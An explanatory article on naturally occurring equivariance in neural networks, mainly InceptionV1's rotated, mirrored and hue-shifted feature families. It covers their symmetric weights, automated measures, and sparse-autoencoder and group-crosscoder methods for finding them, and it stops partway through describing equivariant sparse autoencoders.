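# Naturally occurring equivariance: using symmetry to reduce the work of interpreting neural networks

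## What equivariance is and why it could save work

Naturally occurring equivariance is a symmetry among the parts of a trained neural network. A network that learns to recognise images often ends up with many rotated, mirrored, resized or recoloured copies of the same detector, and the connections among the copies repeat with the same symmetry. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) documented this pattern in the image classifier InceptionV1. They called it natural because it emerged in training without anyone requiring it, whereas engineers build designed equivariance into a network's architecture.

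The finding matters mostly to people who try to work out, part by part, how a network computes its answers. There are far more parts than they have time to examine. Once they understand one part, they have done most of the work of understanding any rotated copies of it.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. In a network like InceptionV1, each neuron multiplies the outputs of neurons in the previous layer by numbers called weights and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. This output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer gives good answers, without anyone deciding what the neurons in the middle layers should respond to.

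InceptionV1 won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet competition, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. Its layers have names such as 3a, 3b and 4a. It has about 10,000 unique neurons, few enough that a small group can hope to look at them all.

Most of the vocabulary for doing so comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first essay in a series on the inner workings of vision networks. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle. In this early work a feature is usually a single neuron, but networks can also spread a feature over several neurons, which makes it harder to interpret. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them, which together carry out a recognisable computation. A feature family is a set of features that are transformed copies of one another.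 The standard example is the curve detectors of layer 3b, which all respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, but each responds most strongly to a different orientation.

Chris Olah, who led this research at OpenAI, compares neurons to the variables in a computer program and weights to its code. The code makes no sense until you know what the variables hold, but then you can read the algorithm from the weights.

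Interpreting a neural network is slow. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to need a week for the ten curve detectors of layer 3b but spent months on them (*Curve Detectors*, 2020). They add that the basic function of a family of neurons is usually visible at a glance, so the months went into checking and detail. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters (a network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights), while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. A model with 200 billion parameters has four million times as many as that circuit.

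Olah was optimistic anyway, for several reasons. Larger networks may have cleaner features. Many more people could do the work if the stakes were high enough. Researchers might find larger structures, comparable to the tissues of a body, that would help them choose which parts to study closely. Circuits also contain recurring patterns, called motifs after a term from systems biology. Equivariance was the motif that had helped most, and Olah credited it with simplifying the curve circuits fiftyfold.

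### Groups, invariance and equivariance

The mathematical definition of equivariance starts with a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. *Approximately Equivariant Neural Processes* (2024) defines a group more exactly as a set with a rule for combining any two members to produce a member of the set. The bracketing of a longer combination makes no difference, one member (the identity) changes nothing, and every member has an inverse. For example, the rotations of an image by multiples of 36 degrees form a group with ten members. Rotating by 36 degrees and then by 72 is the same as rotating by 108, and ten rotations of 36 degrees return the image to its starting position. Mathematicians call this group Z₁₀, since the rotations add up like whole numbers on a ten-hour clock.

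A group can act on different kinds of object. Z₁₀ acts on images by turning them. It can also act on a list of ten numbers, by moving every number along one place and bringing the last round to the front. Equivariance relates two such actions. Let f be a function that takes an image x to a set of activations, and let g be a member of the group. Then f is

- invariant if f(g·x) = f(x), so that transforming the image leaves the activations as they were;
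- equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x), so that transforming the image changes the activations in a matching, predictable way.

On the right-hand side of the second equation, g acts on activations, and this action need not resemble its action on images. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, point out that invariance is the special case in which g leaves the activations unchanged. They consider equivariance more useful inside a network, because invariant features discard the information needed to check whether parts are in the right spatial relation. For example, if an eye detector gives the same output wherever the eye is, a later neuron can't use that output to detect whether the eye is above the snout.

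**Shifting the image.** The classic case is the convolutional network, the type to which InceptionV1 belongs. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results form a feature map, which records where the filter found a match. If I(y) is the image at pixel y and w the filter, the map at position x is

(I ⋆ w)(x) = Σ_y I(y) w(y − x).

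Shifting the image by t replaces I(y) with I(y − t). Renaming the summation variable from y to y + t turns the sum into Σ_y I(y) w(y − (x − t)), which is the old map's value at x − t, so the map has moved by t. The group here is the set of all whole-pixel shifts, and it acts on both the image and the activations by shifting them. Real networks are only approximately equivariant. *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks with Equivariance* (2024) notes that the symmetry fails at the edges of images. Layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones also disturb it.

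A single convolutional filter is not equivariant to rotation. Cohen and Welling show that filtering a rotated image gives the same result as filtering the original image with the filter rotated the opposite way, then rotating the resulting feature map. A layer with only one version of the filter never applies that rotated filter to the original image. But a layer that has learned rotated copies of the filter does, and the result is another neuron's feature map. The stack of maps is therefore equivariant even though each map alone is not. An ordinary convolutional network can acquire a symmetry in this way that its architecture does not supply.

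The ten curve detectors are an example of equivariance. For an image x, let f(x) be the list of their activations at one position, in order of preferred orientation. Suppose the third detector fires strongly and its two neighbours weakly, giving (0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). If we rotate the image by 36 degrees about that position, the arc that excited the third detector now excites the fourth, and the list becomes (0, 0, 2, 9, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The group Z₁₀ acts on the image by rotating it and on the neurons by permuting them.

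Olah and colleagues claim only that the real detectors approximately satisfy the definition, and their caution is warranted. Cammarata and colleagues plotted the responses of the ten neurons around the full circle and found two large gaps and some smaller ones. Neurons that respond to two orientations at once help fill these gaps. Some other families lack a member, or involve transformations that do not form a group.

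### Equivariance without copies

A network can satisfy f(g·x) = g·f(x) without containing transformed copies of neurons. For example, Navarro and Wilkinson (2026), in *On the Equivariant Learning of the Q-tensor Order Parameter*, trained networks to predict from images of rod-shaped molecules how far the molecules line up. The output is two numbers, proportional to the averages of cos 2θ and sin 2θ over the molecules' angles θ. If every molecule rotates by an angle α, the pair of numbers, drawn as a point in the plane, rotates by 2α, so the pair is exactly equivariant under every rotation. After a ten-degree turn, each new number is a mixture of the old two, whereas in a family of rotated copies a turn moves an activation from one neuron to the next. Steerable networks use the same principle for their filters, which they build from a set of functions whose rotations can be calculated, so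 they don't need rotated duplicates.

Copies save work for someone reading a network neuron by neuron, because a description of one neuron in a family of copies also fits the others once the reader changes the angle. A blended representation is structured too, but the reader has to find the rule for the blending before any single neuron makes sense. Evidence that a layer is equivariant therefore doesn't show that it will be easy to read.

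### What the symmetry does to the weights

Copies of neurons would be worth much less if each copy had its own unrelated wiring. Write W(a→b) for the weight from neuron a to neuron b in the next layer, and T(a) for the neuron that responds to the transformed image as a responded to the original. The rule for an equivariant network is then

W(a→b) = W(T(a)→T(b)).

Before the image turns, neuron a contributes its activation times W(a→b) to neuron b. After the turn, the same activation appears at T(a), and equivariance requires T(b) to have the value that b had before. For this to hold for every pattern of activations, the connection from T(a) to T(b) must have the same weight as the one from a to b. *Universal Equivariant Multilayer Perceptrons* (2020) states this condition in terms of orbits. An orbit is the set of all the connections that the group carries into one another, and every connection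 in an orbit has the same weight.

Ordinary convolution obeys the rule for shifts because the weight between two neurons depends only on their relative position. In networks with designed equivariance, engineers also impose the rule for rotations or other transformations. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 learned to follow it approximately, even for rotation, where nothing in the architecture enforces it.

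In an idealised example, two successive layers each have ten detectors, spaced exactly 36 degrees apart. Every detector in the first layer connects to every detector in the second, which makes 100 connections. Without symmetry, a researcher would have to inspect all of them. Equivariance requires connections with the same relative angle to match, so the connection from the detector at 0 degrees to the one at 72 must match those from 36 to 108 and from 72 to 144. There are ten possible relative angles, so ten templates cover all 100 connections.

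If the detectors are also mirror-symmetric, as an arc is about its own axis, then a relative angle of +36 degrees is the mirror image of −36, and the same goes for 72, 108 and 144. The angles 0 and 180 are their own mirror images. That leaves six templates. The templates for 0 and 180 account for 10 connections each, and the other four account for 20 each.

If each layer has n evenly spaced detectors, the n² connections between the layers reduce to n templates, so doubling the size of the family doubles the reduction factor. When a single rotation-invariant neuron feeds the ten detectors, the ten connections reduce to one template.

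In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The grid between the early and late curve detectors in *Zoom In* is five by five, so the 100 connections of the example would hold 2,500 numbers, ten templates would hold 250, and six templates at most 150. The grid has to turn along with the detectors, and Olah and colleagues saw the weights rotate with the orientation of the curve. Even in a network that has learned the symmetry as well as it can, this rotation can't be exact, because a square grid lines up with its own pixels after a quarter turn but not after a turn of 36 degrees.

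### The repeated function and the precedent of convolution

Olah often likens the study of networks to reverse engineering. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program, which a machine can run but people find very hard to read. A compiler sometimes "inlines" a function, pasting its whole body into every place that uses it. An engineer who has only the compiled program then sees many long stretches of code that differ only slightly. Once the engineer realises that they are all copies of one function, they need to read it only once.

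Olah and colleagues compare an equivariant family to such a function. But an engineer has to notice the repetition before writing the function, and they concede that finding the families took a lot of poring over neurons. A neuron may also differ slightly from its supposed copies, or have a small exception in its wiring, and a researcher who reads only the template will miss such differences.

Convolution already saves work in this way, on a much larger scale. A line detector is useful everywhere in an image, so a convolutional network applies the same one at every position. A 100 by 100 feature map contains 10,000 neurons that differ only in position, and a researcher needs to study only one of them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah estimated that a vision model may have 10,000 times fewer unique neurons than a comparable biological network for this reason. Olah's essay *Interpretability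 vs Neuroscience* (2021) gives a count of about 150 million neurons for V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, and about 1,000 for the early layers of InceptionV1. Shared weights can hardly account for all of that 150,000-to-one ratio, since a brain and an image classifier differ in many other ways, but they are a large part of why researchers could examine every early neuron in InceptionV1.

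Without convolution, a network trained on images repeatedly learns the same small edge detectors at different positions, orientations and scales. Convolution builds in the copies at different positions, so the network no longer has to learn them and researchers no longer have to interpret each one. But many filters in the first layer of a well-trained convolutional network still differ only in angle, size or hue. The architecture doesn't identify these filters as copies, so researchers have to find them by inspecting the filters.

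## What reading InceptionV1's neurons and weights showed

Olah and colleagues found feature families by looking through InceptionV1's neurons and noticing repeats. Most types of family are common in some layers and rare in others.

| How the copies differ | Examples | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Detectors for curves, lines and edges | Early layers |
| Scale | Circle detectors | Small circles in early layers, large ones in later layers |
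| Hue | Centre-surround detectors, for one hue in the middle and the opposite hue around it | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | Colour contrast detectors, for one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other | Early layers |
| Left-right reflection | Detectors for dog snouts, S-curves, or a human beside an animal | Middle layers |

In the early layers, the vast majority of features seem to belong to families whose members differ in rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these. Olah and colleagues saw at least some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural images, though nearly all their published examples come from InceptionV1.

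Some rotation families span less than 360 degrees. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors cover every orientation within 180 degrees, and hatch textures repeat after 90 degrees.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, probably because dogs in photographs face left about as often as right but are rarely upside down. Symmetry therefore saves less work in these layers, since a mirrored pair halves the work at best, while a family of ten rotated copies can cut it to a tenth.

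Scale families fit the definition of equivariance less neatly. Enlarging an image shifts the response from a small-circle detector to a large-circle detector, which is usually in a different layer. Once a circle is too large for the largest detector, no other neuron in the family responds to it.

### How hue and rotation interact

Colour contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation. Suppose a detector responds to red on the left and cyan, the opposite hue, on the right. If we move both hues 180 degrees around the colour wheel, we get a detector for cyan on the left and red on the right. Rotating the original detector by 180 degrees gives the same result. Olah and colleagues write this as

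(hue + 180, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180).

A chart of the whole family therefore needs 360 degrees of orientation but only 180 degrees of hue, after which it repeats, shifted by half a turn. For example, twelve hues and twelve orientations give 144 possible labels but only 72 different detectors.

### Looser families

InceptionV1 also has short-snouted and long-snouted versions of the same dog head detectors, and human and dog versions of the same feature. In a network trained on photographs of places, Olah and colleagues found neurons that differ in the camera perspective they respond to. They think these cases are essentially the same thing as equivariance, though they concede that people would not classically call them that.

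One description covers several neurons that differ in a property such as snout length, which may well be useful to someone interpreting the network. These relationships are harder to check than rotation, though. A researcher can easily rotate a picture of a curve, but no simple operation on pixels turns a short snout into a long one, so they would have to find or make matching pairs of images.

### Circuits with the same symmetry

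The weights are a second source of evidence. Equivariance requires matching weights, so Olah and colleagues looked for them in circuits where the inputs, the outputs or both belong to a family.

The high-low frequency detectors are a simple case. Each one responds to a boundary with fine detail on one side and smoother texture on the other, such as the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. Its inputs are two combinations of neurons in the previous layer, one for high-frequency patterns and one for low-frequency patterns, and neither depends on orientation. The detector responds to the high-frequency input on one side and the low-frequency input on the other. The other detectors in the family have the same pattern of weights at different angles. This is an invariant-to-equivariant circuit because it builds a family of rotated detectors from inputs that have no orientation.

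Other circuits go in the opposite direction, from equivariant to invariant. For example, green-purple colour contrast detectors feed a centre-surround neuron that responds to green surrounded by purple. Purple is to the left of green at the left edge of a green patch and to the right of it at the right edge, so the neuron needs excitation from a different contrast detector at each point around the centre. The weights rotate to match, and the neuron responds the same way however the image is turned. Olah and colleagues point out that the weight pattern is the transpose of the one in the high-low circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped. Someone who understands either circuit can therefore understand the other with little extra effort.

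Sometimes one of these circuits directly follows the other. For example, an input for colour in general and an input for black and white combine into detectors, in various orientations, for colour on one side and black and white on the other. Those detectors then combine into neurons for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse.

The same general pattern of weights can also recur at several scales. Small curve detectors feed a small circle detector in layer 3a, and larger ones feed a large circle detector in 4a. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which are mirror images of each other, feed a single detector for dog heads facing either way, with weights that are also flipped left to right.

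### When both layers contain families

Equivariant-to-equivariant circuits are more complicated because the inputs and outputs both change when the image turns. Olah and colleagues give the example of the connection from early to late curve detectors, using four detectors from each layer, spaced 90 degrees apart. An early detector excites the late detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. In both cases the weights follow the tangent of the curve, so the grid of weights turns with the detector.

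The sixteen grids are hard to interpret as a four-by-four matrix, but sorting them by relative angle reduces them to four templates, or three if the arcs are mirror-symmetric.

Hue works similarly, with distance around the colour wheel in place of angle. In one circuit, a centre-surround neuron is excited by the neuron with the same hue in the previous layer and inhibited by neurons with slightly different hues. The weights from neurons with very different hues are close to zero, but in earlier layers such neurons inhibit one another. A template for one pair of layers may therefore be wrong for the next pair.

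A circuit can also be equivariant in one respect and invariant in another. Line detectors fire more strongly when the colours on the two sides of the line differ. Colour contrasts across the line excite the detector, and contrasts along the line inhibit it. If the line turns, the relevant contrast detectors turn with it, but changing the hues makes no difference.

These examples are unusually tidy. Olah and colleagues picked the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and the hue neurons for their simple circuit. Other colour neurons respond to a range of hues, such as yellow to red, and have more complex weights. The evidence is also mostly visual. The diagrams show weights that clearly rotate, but no measure of how closely they match. This seems enough to establish that the symmetry is real, but not to show how well one template describes a typical family.

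### Testing whether the copies are copies

The most direct test of equivariance is to rotate an image and see which neurons fire. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues rotated images that excited one of the ten curve detectors in layer 3b and measured how all ten responded. Each neuron's activation formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

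Photographs are of limited use for this because they aren't labelled with the orientation and radius of their curves. So Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves, varying the two properties separately. The best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape had little effect.

The curve detectors responded to curves of a wide range of radii, and even responded somewhat to straight edges, which are in effect curves with infinite radius. Tighter curves activated them across a wider range of angles, since a tight arc contains more orientations than a flat one. Two detectors in the family can therefore seem to be tuned differently if they are tested on curves with different radii.

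To test whether the neurons responded to curvature or just to any shape at the right orientation, the researchers drew sharp corners and gradually rounded them into arcs. The strongest response rose at each step.

The drawn curves also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius could shift a detector's activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues saw similar sensitivity in other neuron families, as early as the second layer. Two detectors that respond to curves in broadly the same way may therefore still differ a lot on particular images.

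### Where the curve family is irregular

Double curve detectors, the neurons that help fill the gaps between the ten curve detectors, don't fit a template made from single curve detectors, so a researcher has to study them separately. Gorton (2024) later found more curve detectors at missing angles, using a tool that doesn't treat each neuron as one feature.

The family also changes from layer to layer. InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, of which 3b is the third. In the first two, the detectors respond strongly to their preferred orientation and weakly to the one 180 degrees away. The detectors in 3b don't have these weak responses, which Cammarata and colleagues call echoes.

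The circuit from early to late curve detectors suggests how the echoes disappear. For example, each early detector might have an activation of 10 for its preferred curve and 2 for the opposite curve. A late detector adds the activation of the early detector with its own orientation and subtracts the activation of the one with the opposite orientation. Its preferred curve gives 10 − 2 = 8. The opposite curve gives 2 − 10 = −8, which the neuron outputs as zero. The real weights are more complicated, but inhibition between opposite orientations would have this effect.

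In 4a, the fourth layer, the geometric description starts to fail. One neuron there, 4a:406, looks like an upward-facing curve detector with confusing extra responses at two other angles. The images that activate it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. Someone who grouped it with the curve detectors because it looks like one would misunderstand it.

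### How much work the symmetry saved

In the 2021 podcast interview, Olah gave no calculation for the fiftyfold simplification of the curve circuits. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, so a fiftyfold reduction would leave about 1,000 numbers to understand.

The rotations of the ten curve detectors can't produce a factor of 50 alone. Ten rotations can make at most ten weights equivalent, and mirror images raise this to twenty, so exact symmetry of this kind shrinks a circuit by a factor of twenty at most. The rest would have to come from something else, such as larger families in the earlier layers or other symmetries in how the network handles colour and brightness. It seems best to treat 50 as Olah's estimate for one very symmetric circuit, not a rate to expect in other circuits.

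*Curve Detectors* gives a more concrete example of the saving. Some of its experiments needed a lot of manual work, so the researchers concentrated on a single neuron, 3b:379. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into those with a suitable curve, an imperfect curve, a curve at the wrong angle or no curve. His labels matched the activations well. Curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the neuron's expected activation across the dataset, and the researchers attribute much of the rest to noisy images and subtle curves that the labelling missed. Doing the same for all ten neurons would have meant labelling more than 8,000 images.

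The saving depends on the other nine neurons having no unrelated second function. A rotation test wouldn't reveal one, because it only uses pictures of curves. Cammarata and colleagues used an easier check, feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. For every curve detector, the result was a curve, even when they set the method to produce varied images. This makes a major second function unlikely, though a neuron could still have a weak one.

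### Building the detectors by hand

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a new network by hand as another test of their understanding. They based the weights on what they had worked out about how InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors from edges and lines. The artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned ones did, over a range of radii and orientations.

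Building a circuit by hand is a demanding test of an explanation, because a missing step that could go unnoticed in a written account may stop the circuit from working. It is weaker evidence of how the original neurons behave on photographs, because the hand-built neurons did not reproduce their robustness to colour and texture. Even with a close match on drawings, the learned weights could still have small irregularities.

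### What it cost

The search for families took many separate investigations, and researchers also have to check each family for members with slightly different wiring. An architecture with the families built in would remove much of that search. Olah and colleagues trained one such network to see whether similar features would form.

Cammarata and colleagues spent months on the curve detectors, but a second family should take less time. Some of those months went into developing methods that also work on other neurons, such as drawn stimuli and ways to edit circuits. Others went into side questions, such as why curve detectors also respond to small lines perpendicular to the curve.

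Still, the researchers concluded that a complete investigation of these ten neurons would take a book. Symmetry reduces the number of neurons that need close study, but it doesn't make the first one easier to understand. It saves little time per neuron if a researcher only wants the neuron's basic function, which is often visible at a glance. It saves much more time on slow work such as labelling images or tracing weights.

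### A working procedure

The curve studies suggest a procedure that other researchers could follow:

1. Look through feature visualisations for neurons that seem to differ only in angle, size, hue or reflection.
2. Study one of them closely, and do the slow manual experiments on this one.
3. Transform the images that excite it and check that the other neurons respond as expected. Repeat this with drawn images where possible.
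4. Compare the weights between pairs of neurons at equal relative angles, after rotating the grids to line up.
5. Record the gaps, extra responses and unusual connections, and study them separately.

The third and fourth steps are needed to justify applying the description to the other members of the family, even though the family already looks understood after the second step. For rotation, these steps take relatively little work because a computer can generate the test images.

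Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, part of a series of concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks), later suggested that newcomers look for equivariance in the late layers of vision models. Nanda expects families there to be more conceptual than the geometric ones in early layers. The project would probably involve searching OpenAI Microscope, a website with a feature visualisation for every neuron in a range of vision models.

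Nanda writes that understanding one curve detector means we "automatically understand" the others, which is a bit too strong given the gaps and echoes. Nanda's list also includes improving the hand-built curve detectors, for example by adding colour, and trying to build other circuits by hand. But Nanda is unsure how much of this work the field should do, and guesses that additional effort should generally go towards language models.

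## Experiments and automated tools on vision models

Someone who spends months looking through neurons may start to see patterns that aren't there. To guard against this, Olah and colleagues tested their account of InceptionV1 on a different network. If the rotated families contain features useful for recognising images, a network forced to have rotated families should learn similar features.

They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 to classify ImageNet photographs. The architecture forced half of the neurons into families of 16 rotated copies and forced the other half to be rotation-invariant. In layer 3b, the network learned counterparts of four large families in InceptionV1:

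- curve detectors;
- boundary detectors, which combine several cues to find the edges of objects;
- divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out;
- oriented fur detectors, which respond to fur parting in a particular way.

This is good evidence about which features form, since an imagined pattern would be unlikely to reappear in a different architecture. But because this architecture builds in the copies, the result doesn't show that they arise on their own. The comparison was also made by eye, without a score for how many families matched.

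The network's accuracy was "abysmal", which Olah and colleagues attribute to a lack of tuning. Later results suggest that poor accuracy isn't inherent to such networks. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) compares ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with a version equivariant to 90-degree rotations. When both were trained from scratch on nine image datasets, the equivariant version was about 10 percentage points more accurate on average. It was also about 5 points more accurate than a version of the same size that discarded orientation at the end.

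### Are such networks easier to interpret?

Olah and colleagues hoped that the right equivariant architecture would make early vision ten times simpler to understand. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by timing researchers as they interpret an equivariant network and an ordinary one.

The closest thing to a test of whether symmetry makes neural networks easier to interpret is a mouse study that predates the idea. For *A rotation-equivariant convolutional neural network model of primary visual cortex*, Ecker, Sinz and colleagues (2018) recorded 6,005 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse looked at photographs, then trained a network to predict the responses. They wanted to group neurons that perform the same computation at different positions and orientations, so that researchers could study a few types of neuron instead of thousands of individual ones.

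Their network applied every filter at eight orientations, so 16 learned features produced 128 feature maps. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.47 with the real responses, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary network with 128 maps in each layer. A researcher would therefore need to interpret 16 features instead of 128, with no loss of accuracy.

This is encouraging, but Ecker and colleagues didn't measure how long the interpretation took. Many of the 16 features also looked unlike the simple striped filters in textbook accounts of the visual cortex, so a short list of features may still be hard to understand.

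### Measuring equivariance across many models

Manual inspection is too slow for comparing many networks, so two groups developed automatic measures. Their results on model size seem to conflict.

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) compared 410 image classifiers using the Lie derivative, which measures how fast a network departs from equivariance as the image starts to shift, turn or shear. More accurate classifiers had smaller equivariance errors, and so did larger models within the same family. The main source of error was aliasing, in which a grid too coarse for fine detail turns it into false coarse detail that moves by the wrong amount when the image moves.

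Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, looked for matching channels, which are the feature maps of individual neurons. They recorded one channel's map of a transformed image, then searched the layer for the channel whose map of the original image matched it best after the same transformation. Among four versions of a network that differed only in width, the wider ones had less translation equivariance in their intermediate layers. Bruintjes and colleagues suggest that small networks learn equivariant features because they need to represent images efficiently.

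The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Gruver and colleagues ranked models by their final outputs, where Bruintjes and colleagues also found little difference between wide and narrow networks. The difference in transformations probably explains less. Bruintjes and colleagues used whole-pixel shifts, which miss aliasing, while Gruver and colleagues used tiny continuous shifts. But Gruver and colleagues saw similar trends with shifts of up to ten pixels.

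The models also differed. The 410 classifiers varied in training data and methods as well as size, while the four networks were small-image classifiers from a single family. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) later found that larger models generally did worse on another measure of equivariance. There doesn't seem to be a general relationship between size and equivariance.

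Channel matching is the more relevant measure for finding copies, because it searches for a partner for each neuron. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, Bruintjes and colleagues found much more rotation equivariance than invariance in the early and middle layers. Different channels therefore contained rotated versions of the same feature, as Olah and colleagues had seen by eye in InceptionV1. Adding rotated digits to the training data made no visible difference to these layers.

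However, the method only works for rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. In a family of ten evenly spaced curve detectors, neighbors are 36 degrees apart, so a 90-degree rotation takes each detector to an orientation halfway between two others. The measure would therefore understate the symmetry of this family, which is the best known.

Newer measures compare whole layers. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) checks whether the pattern of similarities among a set of images stays the same when all the images are rotated, which doesn't require knowing how the activations transform. Gruver and colleagues' measure assumes that rotating the image only rotates each feature map, so it measures an error even in some networks that are exactly equivariant by design.

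*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) measures equivariance and invariance separately. In a standard convolutional network, the equivariance score started at about 0.95 and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Neither measure tests for rotated copies of individual neurons.

### Curve detectors that no single neuron represents

Inspecting neurons and matching channels both assume that each neuron represents one feature. But a network can represent more features than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons, which is called superposition.

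Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features. The first feature produces the activations (1, 0), the second (0, 1) and the third (0.7, 0.7). A researcher who studies the neurons separately will find the first two features, but will also see both neurons respond to something else, because the third feature has no neuron of its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such features. It rewrites a layer's activations x as

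x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Each dᵢ is a pattern of activations from a learned dictionary, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and high total feature strength, so the SAE tends to use only a few features at a time. In the example, the SAE could build (0.7, 0.7) from the first two entries, with a total strength of 1.4. A third entry for that pattern would need a strength of only about 1, so the penalty favours learning it.

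In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's five early layers. For layer 3b, the dictionary had eight entries for every neuron in the part that contains the curve detectors. Gorton tested the entries on drawn curves, as Cammarata and colleagues had tested the neurons. Some closely matched known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations in the gaps between them.

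Gorton also examined one of the double curve detectors. The SAE split it mainly into two single curve features and another double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with a stronger penalty. The double curve feature became weaker and the single curve features stronger, which supports this suspicion.

A family of neurons can therefore lack a member even when the network represents the missing feature. Some of the irregularities that Olah and colleagues described may come from treating each neuron as one feature. For example, most parts of the double curve neuron fit the family's template. Symmetry may therefore apply to more of the network than it appears to when neurons are examined individually.

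Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim they show a general trend. It is also unclear how many curve detectors there are. Gorton mentions evidence that they form a continuous range, in which case the number an SAE finds may depend partly on its dictionary size.

SAEs have also revealed a family of curve detectors in a vision transformer, a network that processes images as a grid of patches. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers labelled about 6,600 SAE features by hand. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a specific angle, and together they covered all angles. People also rated the SAE features as much more interpretable than individual neurons. Neurons in vision transformers tend to respond to several unrelated things, so a search for families of neurons might find very little.

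### Finding families automatically

A dictionary with eight times as many entries as neurons also takes longer to search for families. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated this search. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several related sets of activations using the same features. In a group crosscoder, the sets come from transformed versions of one image. The method works as follows:

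1. Make 32 versions of an image: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their reflections.
2. Record the activations of layer 3b at one point in the image, following that point as the image turns. This gives 32 blocks of numbers.
3. Train the crosscoder to predict all 32 blocks from the block for the untransformed image. Each dictionary entry then has 32 blocks too, which describe what the layer does when a feature is present and the image turns or flips.
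4. Compare each pair of entries. Rearrange the blocks of one entry to imitate each rotation or reflection, calculate its cosine similarity to the other entry each time, and keep the highest value. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.
5. Use these similarities to draw a map that places related features close together.

A smaller example shows why the rearrangement matters. Take three curve detectors, 120 degrees apart, and ignore reflections. When a curve excites the first detector, turning the image excites the second and then the third, so the entry for this curve is

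(1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1).

The entry for a curve that excites the second detector is

(0,1,0), (0,0,1), (1,0,0).

These two features are rotated copies of each other, although the cosine similarity of their entries is 0. If we move the last block of the second entry to the front, the entries become identical and their similarity is 1.

On the resulting map, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already proposed for 3b. The clusters also had some internal order. For example, the cluster of divots and corners ran from more angular to more curved features. On a similar map for an ordinary SAE, the boundaries between families were much less clear.

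The blocks also show each feature's symmetry. A curve detector's blocks match again only after a full turn, while a line detector's match after half a turn.

The evidence is mostly visual: two maps, and plots for three example features, all from one layer of one network. Gorton doesn't report how many features were clustered correctly. The comparison with the ordinary SAE is also uneven, because only the group crosscoder's map used a similarity measure that ignores orientation. Some of the clearer separation may come from that measure rather than from better features.

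Still, the method could replace much of the search through feature visualisations. It does not test whether the weights between families match, so a researcher would have to check those separately.

### One dictionary entry for every orientation

A group crosscoder finds rotated copies and groups them, but still learns a separate entry for each copy. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to learn a single entry for all of them.

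Unless a network is rotation-invariant, rotating an image changes the activations that an object in it produces. Each dictionary entry in an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one fixed pattern, so the SAE needs four entries to represent the object at four orientations. If the dictionary is too small for this, the SAE learns entries that don't match the true features. A larger dictionary can contain many overlapping entries, which are also hard to interpret.

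Erdogan and Lucic assume that turning the image changes the patterns but not the strengths of the features. If ψ(x) is the network's activations for image x, and g is a rotation, then

ψ(g·x) = Σᵢ zᵢ(x) ρ(g) Dᵢ.

The strengths zᵢ(x) are the same for every orientation, while the matrix ρ(g) transforms each pattern Dᵢ. Their method learns the two parts separately:

- An invariant SAE takes the activations for an image at any orientation and reconstructs the activations for a standard orientation.
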